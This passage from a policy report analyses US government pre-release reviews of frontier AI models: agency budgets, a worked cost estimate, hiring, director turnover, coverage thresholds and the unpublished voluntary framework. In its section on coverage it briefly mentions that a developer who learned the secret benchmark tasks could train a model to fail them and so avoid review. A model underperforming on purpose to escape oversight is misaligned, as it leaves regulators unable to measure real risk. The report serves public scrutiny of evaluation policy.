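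The NSA's spending on reviews is classified. The government publishes overall totals for intelligence but not the budgets of individual agencies, so outsiders can't tell whether the Director has five people or 500 working on covered models. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports a Pentagon request for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Reviewers might get to use some of that infrastructure, but that doesn't make the request funding for reviews.

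The Energy Department publishes its budget but keeps the details of some weapons work secret. The Senate's draft would give the department $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. Nobody can work out from that total what the department's laboratories spend on testing AI models.

The public can therefore examine whether CAISI's $10 million is well spent, but only people with security clearances can do the same for the NSA, whose Director makes the determination.

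### A worked example: the cost of a 30-day review

There seems to be no official price for a review. The estimate below is an illustrative calculation made for this report, and several of its inputs are assumptions.

Staff cost is the most certain input. In its request for CAISI, NIST budgeted $3.7 million in salaries and $1.4 million in benefits for the equivalent of 25 full-time employees, or about $203,000 each per year. I assume that ten people work on a review for 60 days, with 30 days for testing and 30 for preparation and writing up. That is 1.64 years of work, or $334,000.

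Computing costs are harder to estimate. If the testers rented 250 advanced AI processors around the clock for 30 days at $3 an hour each, they would use 180,000 processor-hours and pay $540,000. The number of processors and the price are assumptions, and a long test in which hundreds of AI agents attack a simulated network could cost far more.

The review would therefore cost about $874,000. The table shows how many complete reviews different budgets would pay for, including the $20 million and $100 million that bills and drafts in Congress would authorize for CAISI. The middle column assumes that half the budget goes to other work, such as standards, basic research and management. The last column uses NIST's expectation of four published reports a year on a base of $11 million, or $2.75 million per report.

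| Annual budget | Reviews if all the money goes to them | Reviews if half does | Published reports at NIST's expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| $20 million | 22 | 11 | 7 |
| $100 million | 114 | 57 | 36 |

CAISI's record is better than the table suggests. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026. If it did them all after its first testing agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. A budget of $10 million to $15 million a year would then leave at most about $600,000 for each. Many were probably smaller than the review in the example, or relied on people and computers that someone else paid for.

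Whether $10 million is enough depends on how many models developers submit. If each of the five developers with testing agreements submitted four models a year, which is also an assumption, CAISI would need $17.5 million for those 20 reviews alone. A budget of $20 million could just cover them if CAISI did little else. At $100 million, money would probably no longer be the main constraint, because 57 reviews a year would occupy the equivalent of 94 full-time testers.

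The result is most sensitive to the cost of computing. If computing cost three times as much, $10 million would pay for at most five reviews, even if none of it went to other work. If developers supplied computing free, the same money would pay for 29, which gives an agency with a small budget a clear reason to accept.

### Who should pay

An annual appropriation is the best protection against pressure from developers, because it means CAISI doesn't need their money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more funding, according to the Associated Press, but lobbying for the center's budget gives a company much less influence over it than paying the center directly would.

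The risk with appropriations is political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this closeness will bring the center more money. It might, but testers could then reasonably worry that an unwelcome finding would reduce next year's budget.

The White House can also try to keep an agency from spending money that Congress has already provided. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the budget year that they expire before Congress has to answer. Akin expects Representative Rosa DeLauro and Senator Patty Murray, the Democrats in line to lead the two appropriations committees, to insist on limits on the practice.

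Congress could make CAISI's funding more secure without increasing it. It could replace "up to" with "at least" in the appropriation and let the center keep the money available for two years. There is a precedent for the second change in the Commerce Department, where the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed letting the International Trade Administration keep $102 million of its budget available until September 2028.

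Payments between agencies are useful for particular jobs. NIST already receives $1.5 million from the Justice Department for its work on law enforcement standards. The NSA could pay CAISI to run a set of hacking tests, or CAISI could pay an Energy Department laboratory to examine a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Agencies need legal authority for such payments, but they can generally buy services from one another.

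The money would come from inside the government, so developers would gain no influence over the result. But the paying agency would choose what to pay for. If the NSA became CAISI's main customer, biological risks could easily get less attention than hacking, and CAISI might hesitate to contradict the NSA Director about a model. Transfers can also stop suddenly when the paying agency has its own problems.

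One advantage of charging developers fees is that the budget would grow with the number of models. The Commerce Department already has a large agency that works this way, the Patent and Trademark Office. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give it $5.16 billion, fully offset by fees. It also seems fair that a company about to profit from a powerful model should pay to have it examined. An $874,000 fee would matter little to Google, but it could deter a startup.

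But an inventor who wants an American patent has to go to the patent office, whereas a developer can decline a review under EO 14409, and a fee would give it one more reason to do so. CAISI might then be tempted to make its reviews quick and undemanding to keep developers taking part. Fees would make more sense if Congress made reviews compulsory and set an annual charge that didn't depend on the result or on how many tests the examiners ran.

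CAISI would need permission from Congress to keep the fees, because federal law generally requires officials to pay money they receive into the Treasury. The Senate's draft explicitly gives the International Trade Administration such permission for $12 million in fees.

Donated computing is the most tempting option and the one that makes it hardest for reviewers to stay independent of the donor. These donations can be large. The British government is providing £100 million for a planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury. At the companies' own prices, their contribution could be worth twice the government's.

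Some free computing is unavoidable in a review. The developer has to let examiners use the model, usually on its own machines, and it would be odd to charge them for testing a product at the government's request. But if the developer can limit how much they use, the limit could end a test just before the model succeeded at a difficult attack. A developer that sees the examiners' requests can also learn what the test contains. CAISI could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance on a minimum amount of use and on who may read the records.

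Donations for CAISI's other work are harder to justify. If OpenAI's credits funded the center's general research, CAISI would risk losing them when it reported a dangerous flaw in an OpenAI model. The Energy Department's supercomputers could replace some of those credits. They would help less with the reviews, because a developer would have to copy its unreleased model onto government machines, and many would refuse for fear of theft.

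## Staffing reviews

More money would help CAISI only if the center could use it to hire people, and the evidence on that is mixed. Its notices on USAJOBS, the federal government's job site, cite a "severe shortage of candidates". Yet NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams and no openings. The most likely reason is that Congress had not funded the 34 additional positions NIST had requested for the center for the fiscal year that began the next day.

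### The skills a review needs

To test a model that acts as an agent, engineers have to build an environment for it, such as a copy of a company's network with realistic flaws, and record every step it takes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies these evaluations, told the Associated Press that examiners who check only the final answer can miss a huge mistake along the way. Most people who are good at building these environments learned at AI companies or a few independent testing organizations. The government had little reason to train people to do this until recently.

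Specialists in offensive cyber work find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. In a review, they judge whether an attack a model devised would work against a real target. The government employs many of these specialists, but mostly in the NSA and the military, which want them for their own operations. CAISI has looked for people with at least a year of specialized experience in areas like exploit development or reverse engineering (working out how a program works by taking it apart). It also wants them to explain their findings to senior officials.

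Examiners in biology and chemistry must be able to tell a recipe that would work in a laboratory from one that only sounds plausible. CAISI's Chem/Bio team also tests specialized models that predict or design molecules, and the center has advertised on USAJOBS for someone to design and run evaluations of biological models. Few people have both worked for years in a laboratory and written software tests. Many of the government's experts on biological weapons work in other departments.

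The government keeps knowledge of nuclear weapons scarce. Federal law treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, and most of the experts work for the Energy Department's laboratories. None of CAISI's six teams covers nuclear weapons, so the center depends on experts borrowed from other agencies.

Statisticians should be easier to find at a measurement laboratory like NIST, but those who also understand how language models behave are scarce. If a model breaks into a test network in three of ten attempts and its predecessor did so in two, a statistician can explain why that difference means very little. CAISI's Applied Systems team does this sort of work. It runs uplift studies and checks whether tests measure what their designers think they measure.

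Finally, a review needs engineers who can run tests on classified networks and protect an unreleased model from theft. Under EO 14409, access to covered models requires protections against "insider risk", meaning theft or sabotage by the government's own staff. Cloud companies and defense contractors compete for the same engineers.

### Security clearances

Every CAISI employee must be a US citizen, a condition that excludes many of the researchers at American AI companies.

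Some jobs require a security clearance. CAISI's offensive cyber job was open only to applicants who already had TS/SCI clearance, which covers top-secret material and especially sensitive intelligence. A notice for the center's lead biologist, reproduced on Pharma Diversity Job Board, has the same condition. CAISI's USAJOBS notice for engineers to test the security of AI agents lists no clearance requirement. People who build test environments or analyze results can do much of their work without a clearance if the tests contain nothing classified. Work on nuclear weapon designs generally requires an Energy Department clearance, and engineers who run classified computers need one too.

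A background investigation for a top-secret clearance commonly takes many months. CAISI avoids that wait by hiring people who already have clearance, but this mostly limits it to current and former soldiers, intelligence officers and contractors. A skilled hacker who has spent her career at Google can't apply. CAISI could instead hire her for unclassified work while investigators check her background. That would suit much of what CAISI does, though not the advertised cyber job, which requires "immediate access to classified intelligence".

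Agencies must staff classified reviews with people they already employ or can borrow, because none can recruit and clear a specialist within the 30 days of early access that EO 14409 allows.

### How many people the agencies have

Transformer reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but doesn't give CAISI's headcount. CAISI's budget implies a rough upper limit. At the $203,000 per employee that NIST used in its own request, CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for 49 people if none of it went to computing. The appropriation therefore probably pays for well below 49 people, and the 34 positions NIST requested would increase that number by at least two-thirds. The limit excludes borrowed experts and guest researchers. The Associated Press reports that the center has lost staff, but not how many.

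The British institute has a smaller lead over CAISI in staff than in funding. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's, so it has at most about twice as much to spend per employee.

The NSA doesn't have to tell the public how many people work in its AI Security Center, because a 1959 law lets the agency keep the size of its workforce secret. Congress can ask for the figure in a closed hearing.

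CISA's staff losses are much better documented. The agency has nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Matishak (2026), in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*, reports that it lost one-third of its staff. Together, these figures imply that CISA shrank from about 3,000 people to about 2,000.

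The administration's fiscal 2027 budget would eliminate about 867 more positions at CISA. That would leave roughly 1,100 people if all those positions are now filled, but some are probably vacant. The proposed cuts affect staff who work with outside organizations and help protect infrastructure. Their contacts make CISA useful in choosing trusted partners.

CISA also lacks a permanent leader. Jen Easterly, its last Senate-confirmed director, left in January 2025, and Nick Andersen has been acting director since February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir's LoSapio to Lead CISA*. The NSA Director must consult the head of CISA, currently Andersen, about covered models. On November 9, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA.

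At LoSapio's hearing on November 19, Senator Elissa Slotkin asked whether he supported CISA's loss of 1,000 people. He replied that he couldn't comment from outside the agency, according to *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026). He promised the committee a study of the gaps but did not commit to hiring more staff, CyberScoop reported in *Dems call CISA nominee 'disqualified' after nomination hearing*. House Democrats had already introduced a bill in September requiring an assessment of how many people CISA needs.

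### Hiring routes and pay

Agencies can recruit reviewers in several ways. The speeds in the table are approximate, and "federal ceiling" means the legal limit on ordinary federal salaries, which is $197,200 in 2026.

| Route | Speed | Pay | Main difficulty for reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil service | Often three months or more, plus any clearance | Federal ceiling | Formal ranking of candidates slows the choice |
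| Direct-hire authority | Faster, with no ranking, but any clearance still takes as long | Federal ceiling | Only for jobs with a recognized shortage or urgent need |
| Exchange from universities and laboratories | Depends on the lender and the program's calendar | Often the lender's usual salary | People leave after a few years |
| Contractors | Fast if a suitable contract exists | Set by the contractor | The firm may also work for developers |
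| Tech Force | Depends on recruitment rounds and placement | Federal ceiling | Few recruits are likely to have clearances or long experience |

CAISI has relied on direct-hire authority, under which it doesn't rate and rank qualified applicants or give preference to veterans. The authority speeds up selection but doesn't allow a higher salary. NIST's own pay-for-performance system gives managers more freedom over raises, but salaries are still subject to the ceiling. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary range of $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist in December 2025. The range for the cyber job in 2026 was $121,785 to $197,200, according to FreshGovJobs, a site that reposts federal vacancies.

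Leading AI companies commonly advertise salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares in the company. An engineer who moved from a $300,000 job to the top of CAISI's pay range would lose about a third of her salary, not counting the shares. Biologists and nuclear weapons specialists would usually give up less, because most of their other employers pay less than AI companies do.

Federal jobs have traditionally made up for lower pay with job security, but CAISI can offer less of it than other agencies. Its cyber and agent-security appointments can run for up to four years without a new competition. New employees may also have to serve a trial year, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. The center can, however, offer early access to several companies' unreleased models and work with the intelligence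 agencies. It also has an office in San Francisco, so an engineer at a company there could join without moving.

Applicants who answer the optional essay questions must certify that they did so without help from AI.

#### Borrowed staff and contractors

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits as alternatives to a federal job. The Applied Systems team also takes on researchers through a National Academies program that selects people in February and August. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) advertised a post elsewhere in NIST on AI and infrastructure security, through a program for university researchers. These routes suit long research projects better than testing a model at short notice.

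The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow more experienced staff from universities and federally funded research centers, usually for two years and at most four. The home institution can keep paying the person's normal salary and bill the agency for some or all of it, so the federal pay ceiling matters much less. Agencies can't use the law to borrow staff from ordinary companies.

The BRIDGE AI Act would have CISA run a pilot program to bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, research centers, universities and private companies, according to Executive Gov. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced it in November 2026 as one of four House Republican bills on AI and cybersecurity. The program could help CISA, which has lost a third of its staff. But if the specialists came from OpenAI or Google, CISA would have to keep them away from reviews of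 their employer's models and its competitors' models. A specialist from a bank or a power company would be easier to assign. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress takes office in January 2027, it will expire and Fong would have to introduce it again.

Contractors can supply cleared staff quickly and pay them market rates, but they also have other customers. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the use of independent firms to evaluate their companies' safety practices, and the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. A firm that worked for OpenAI and also tested its models for the government would risk offending a customer whenever it reported unfavorable results. An agency can ask contractors about such ties and exclude those with a stake in the result, but the field is so small that few might remain.

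#### The Tech Force

EO 14409 directed the Office of Personnel Management to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a program that brings technologists into government for limited terms. The order doesn't reserve any of them for model reviews. Most will presumably work on the networks that the rest of section 2 is meant to protect. Some could help build test environments, which often doesn't require a clearance.

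Scott Kupor, who heads the personnel office and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, is well placed to propose a faster way to hire reviewers. But Congress would have to pass a law to raise the cap on ordinary federal salaries.

### Collin Burns and conflicts of interest

The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them. Collin Burns, who became CAISI's director in April 2026 and held the job for four days, had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that he moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job.

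The reported reason was Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about those ties. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays the Post's reporting slightly differently, saying that the White House acted after realizing Burns had worked at Anthropic. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic.

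An official who owns shares in a developer can get richer by approving its model. Burns had dealt with that problem by giving up his equity, but he could still have favored former colleagues or hoped to return to the company. These worries are reasonable even about an honest person. Federal ethics rules usually address them by keeping a new official out of matters that involve a recent employer for a year, unless the agency authorizes an exception. That remedy works better for a junior tester than for a director. A director recused from matters involving Anthropic would have missed much of the job, because Anthropic is one of five developers with testing agreements and its Mythos model was the most urgent case of the spring.

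The administration therefore had a reasonable argument against Burns, but the reported reasons seem to have more to do with its dispute with Anthropic than with his finances. It has not generally treated work in the technology industry as disqualifying. Its nominee for CISA comes from Palantir, a large government contractor, and CAISI kept Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI and is now the center's head of AI safety.

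CAISI can manage conflicts of interest without excluding everyone from industry. Its employees in cyber and agent-security jobs must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and again every year. The center could also publish a rule on selling shares and stepping aside from reviews of a former employer's models, and apply it before announcing an appointment. After what happened to Burns, candidates have reason to want that settled before they give up equity and move.

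### The directors after Burns

Chris Fall replaced Burns the same month. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and later worked at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. In MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, a Commerce Department spokesperson praised his "scientific leadership". Fall knew the government well and had no reported ties to a frontier developer, so he was a politically safer choice than Burns, but he had less experience building the models.

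Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official then said his appointment had been interim from the start. That may be true, but those three months included the export controls on Anthropic's models and much of the work on the voluntary framework. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, he was the third head of AI testing to leave in about a year.

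Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director of CAISI. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation about two weeks earlier, on July 6. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. CAISI formally reports to the NIST director, so Raman now supervises himself. He had been considering candidates for the permanent job before Fall's resignation became public. The center still had no permanent director when the Associated Press published its account on November 8, and no appointment appears to have followed.

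An acting director can keep tests going, but one who also runs the rest of NIST will find it harder to spend a week arguing with the NSA about a disputed result or to persuade a reluctant engineer to take a pay cut.

### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press did not name the White House office that CAISI staff were asked to report to informally. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which summarizes an October report by The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the move to coordination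 problems with the Commerce Department.

Cairncross, who was at one end of that reporting line, lost his job in November. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that Stephen Miller, who had recently become White House chief of staff, moved quickly to replace him. The administration chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him, but she can't do the job until the Senate confirms her. Jay Clayton is filling in, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If the plan still applies, three of CAISI's senior people would answer partly to Clayton, who is also the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the Super Intelligence Force.

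Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or bury CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan experts serve the public best in this work. The administration had already stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June, months before the new arrangement was reported, and had removed a director over his former employer. Neither step required testers to report to the White House, but both make interference with unwelcome findings seem more plausible.

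Others see a chance for the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. This is plausible too, because CAISI's formal independence has not given it much influence. Transformer reports that the center had only a peripheral part in the decisions on Anthropic's models, although it seems to have tested one of them days before Anthropic had to take it offline. The NSA Director must also consult Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, among other officials, about covered models. CAISI could get its findings to the NSA through them before a determination, which EO 14409 doesn't otherwise guarantee. Britain has a similar link, since the chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister on AI.

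Both readings could be true, since CAISI could become more influential inside the government while outsiders find it harder to trust. The promised benefits were not yet visible by early December, when CAISI still had roughly its old budget and no permanent director. CAISI officials could give the White House the technical advice it wants through regular briefings, while the NIST director keeps control of the tests and the written findings. That would work better if the NIST director were not also running CAISI.

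## Deciding which models are covered and getting access to them

Under EO 14409, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, agree on terms, give it access and then wait up to 30 days before releasing the model to its first outside users. The administration has not published instructions for any of these steps. Outsiders know about them from the order's short text, what people briefed at the White House told journalists, and CAISI's older agreements with developers.

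### Asking whether a model is covered

A developer can ask about a model that is still under development. Companies plan launches months ahead and want to know whether to leave time for a review, but the threshold depends on what a model can do, which nobody can measure reliably until training is nearly finished. A developer may therefore get no useful answer if it asks early, but if it waits, it may have to move its launch. The order sets no deadline for the government's reply.

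The reply depends on the classified benchmarking process. In an ordinary hacking benchmark, testers give every model the same tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it or taking over a copy of a company's network. They repeat each task, because a model that fails twice may succeed the third time, and turn the results into a score. A model counts as covered if its score reaches the threshold. The administration has not disclosed its tasks, scoring or threshold, so its process may differ.

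There is a good case for keeping the tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to fail them and avoid a review. Some tasks may also use flaws in real software that nobody has fixed yet. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, because a company could learn roughly which abilities lead to a review without seeing the tasks.

The order tells agencies to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers as appropriate. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) takes this to include the threshold for coverage. On a narrower reading, agencies share only the test results. A company might then learn, for example, that its model scored 62 but not that coverage starts at 65, and it would have little idea whether its next model would be covered.

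### Measuring computing or capability

Earlier rules avoided this problem by basing coverage on the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train a model. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* by the consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026). The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill in Congress, uses the same number, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

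A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) and by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just below the American threshold and nine times the European one.

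| | Training-compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | Very large models, including some that are poor at hacking | Models that do well on the tests, whatever their size |
| Misses | Small or efficient models, and skills that developers add cheaply after the main training | Skills outside the tests, and skills that the testers fail to bring out |
| Lets a developer predict | Nearly everything, before training starts | Little until the model exists, and less if the tests are secret |

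For a review of hacking risks, a capability threshold is a better basis than a compute threshold for the final decision on which models are covered, because it measures what the government is worried about. Training compute is only a rough substitute, and it gets rougher as developers learn to train equally good models with less of it. But a compute threshold is a very good way for developers to know in advance that they should ask whether a model is covered.

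The government has dealt with a similar problem in export controls. De Mooy points out that for decades it has published thresholds, such as encryption key length or hardware performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Manufacturers could look up the thresholds and work out their own obligations. De Mooy suggests doing the same for AI, with a public screen based on computing or named abilities, backed by secret tests.

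The analogy is imperfect because two competent teams can get very different results from the same model if one of them gives it better tools or more attempts, whereas a manufacturer and a government laboratory will count the same number of bits in a key. Published limits also encourage companies to design products that fall just below them, as Nvidia did with slower processors for China after the 2022 export rules.

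Even so, a public screen would be an improvement. Agencies could invite any developer to contact them if it used more than 10²⁶ operations, or if its own tests showed that a model could break into a well-defended network without human help. The secret benchmark would still determine whether the model was covered. A developer whose harmless model met either criterion would lose some time, but other developers could plan their launches with more confidence.

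### What the framework seems to contain

Officials went over the voluntary framework with companies on August 4, the day after the White House declared it final. No full text appears to have leaked, but people who knew about the briefings described parts of it to journalists.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The developer of a closed-source model keeps the model's files private and lets customers use it as a service, whereas anyone can download an open model's files. Axios' sources said neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition.

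If the report is right, this definition differs from the order's, which depends only on cyber capabilities. The framework may be broader in one way, because "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. It may be narrower in another, because "state of the art" is relative. A model that qualified in August could drop out by December because its rivals had improved, even though it was still just as good at breaking into networks.

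The order also does not distinguish between open and closed models. The NSA Director could apparently decide that an open model was covered, and its developer would then have no framework to use.

Leaving out open models is the most questionable choice in the reported text. A company that discovers a problem in a closed model can restrict access to it, but it can't recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the case for checking open models before release is stronger. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, but that doesn't explain why they shouldn't be examined beforehand.

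Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, observes that the exclusion leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open ones from China's Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies were never likely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, so in practice the exclusion matters more for American developers of open models. Nolan reports that even companies working with such models don't know whether they could submit one. Some people think the exclusion will help these companies by sparing them a regulatory obstacle, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

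Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testers then examine nearly the same model that customers will use, but the developer has little time left to address any problems they find.

A late review also misses the period when a company's staff use a new model internally. This was a concern in August because a secret, unreleased OpenAI model had contributed to a break-in in July at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes a letter in which Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Treasury about oversight of unreleased models after that incident and others. A framework that begins a few weeks before release would do little about such incidents.

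### Who has seen the framework, and why it is secret

Three sources told Axios that the White House does not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Only participating companies will get the details. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on October 13. It appears not to have been released by early December.

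Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026), citing Politico. Shortly before the August 4 briefing, Semafor reported that these three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details, probably meaning those of the finished version.

Accounts of the briefing differ slightly. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among the attendees. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. There was more than one meeting that day, which may explain the difference. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), developers of open-source models mostly did not get a preview.

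The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Nothing in the order requires publication, so the White House may keep the framework private, but the official's remark doesn't explain why it should.

There are better reasons to keep the document private, but they don't justify hiding the definition of a covered model from the companies that have to apply it. A detailed account of how the government stores unreleased models would help a thief, which is a reason to withhold those passages. Officials can also revise a private text more easily after the first few reviews, but they could label a published version provisional instead.

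#### The critics' questions

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on the day it declared the framework complete. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), they asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know what standards the government uses to decide that a model is too risky and which officials apply them. They also asked whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can present technical evidence or appeal.

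De Mooy proposes a similar test. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out:

- what makes a model covered
- how long a review can last, and what happens when time runs out
- who gets early access, and by what criteria
- how a developer can challenge a decision
- what the public will learn, and when.

The order does poorly by this standard. Its 30-day limit partly answers the question about time, but the order leaves the other questions to a framework that most of these people can't read.

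Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models. If the American nondisclosure terms covered the model itself, a developer might have to withhold it from the institute until the 30 days were over. The institute would then have to rush its tests or start them after other people were already using the model.

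Groups on the right as well as the left want the framework published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 27 other organizations sent Trump a letter on September 9. The signatories included Conner's think tank and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns against regulation. They asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details to be made public, but accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential.

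The letter also argues that sharing a framework with only the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is probably modest for now, because many companies with less advanced systems seem likely to fall outside the framework. It would become serious for a small company that trained an unexpectedly strong model, because that company would have a few weeks to learn rules that OpenAI had helped edit.

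Conner goes further in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, warning that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through a competitor's in which he or his family had invested. Conner presents this as hypothetical and cites no instance of it. Outsiders would find such favoritism hard to notice. De Mooy suggests that the government publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the outcomes were. That would make favoritism easier to spot without revealing anything about the tests.

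### The agreements with CAISI

Developers were giving the government early access to models through agreements with CAISI long before the framework existed. The August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships continue under updated memorandums of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Such memorandums record what each side intends to do and are often unenforceable in court.

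Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with agreements on May 5, 2026. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) describes their deal as renegotiated, but NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the earlier partnerships were renegotiated and the new agreements build on them.

The announcement is the fullest public description of what the companies agreed to. The agreements allow tests before and after release, some of them in classified settings. They also support the exchange of information, so that a company can choose to use the findings to improve its product.

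The announcement doesn't make clear whether a company has to offer CAISI every new model, how early it must do so, or whether anything happens if it doesn't, and the agreements don't appear to be public. NIST's wording suggests that companies have a good deal of freedom. It says that the agreements "enable" evaluations and that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Some developers therefore apparently supply only the ordinary version, whose safeguards can hide what the model is able to do.

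#### Meta's position

In June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement. The government was urging it to share its models, and the company said it hoped to sign soon, according to *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026). No agreement appears to have been announced since.

Meta attended the August 4 briefing, and Nolan writes that the companies there agreed to the proposed arrangement. That would make Meta a supporter of the voluntary framework, but it doesn't show that the company has signed anything with CAISI or submitted a model. The order doesn't require companies to have an agreement with CAISI to use the framework, so Meta could take part without one.

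#### How the agreements relate to the framework

Under the agreements, CAISI can examine any model that a developer offers, for biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, and can keep examining it after release. The framework applies only to covered models, and the order provides for access during a limited period before release.

Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror the evaluations already under way. If it does, a company like OpenAI may notice little change beyond the involvement of more officials. But it's not publicly known whether a developer can satisfy both the framework and the existing evaluations by giving access once. If not, two groups of testers could request the same model in the same month under different rules, and the developer's engineers would have to support both. The sensible solution is a single grant of access that lets CAISI and the NSA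 share results. For the five companies with agreements, the existing terms would be a natural starting point.

### The terms of access

A developer and the government must agree on terms for protecting a covered model before the developer hands it over. The Federal Register text lists confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure as subjects for these terms, but gives no details.

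The model's weights, the files that contain everything it learned in training, are the most valuable thing at stake. Someone who copied them could run the model without paying the developer. A developer can avoid this risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting testers send requests over a secure connection. This works well for unclassified tests, but the requests in a classified test may be secret. If they are, the developer has to put a copy of the model in a facility approved for secret work.

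The reported framework has models stored in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but doesn't specify whose employees, which a company would need to know before deciding whether to take part. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be an unusually strong condition, because those staff still have to finish the model, fix its faults and prepare the launch. The limit might instead apply to government employees, which would fit the order's concern with insider risk, or to both groups, with exceptions for people who need access for their work.

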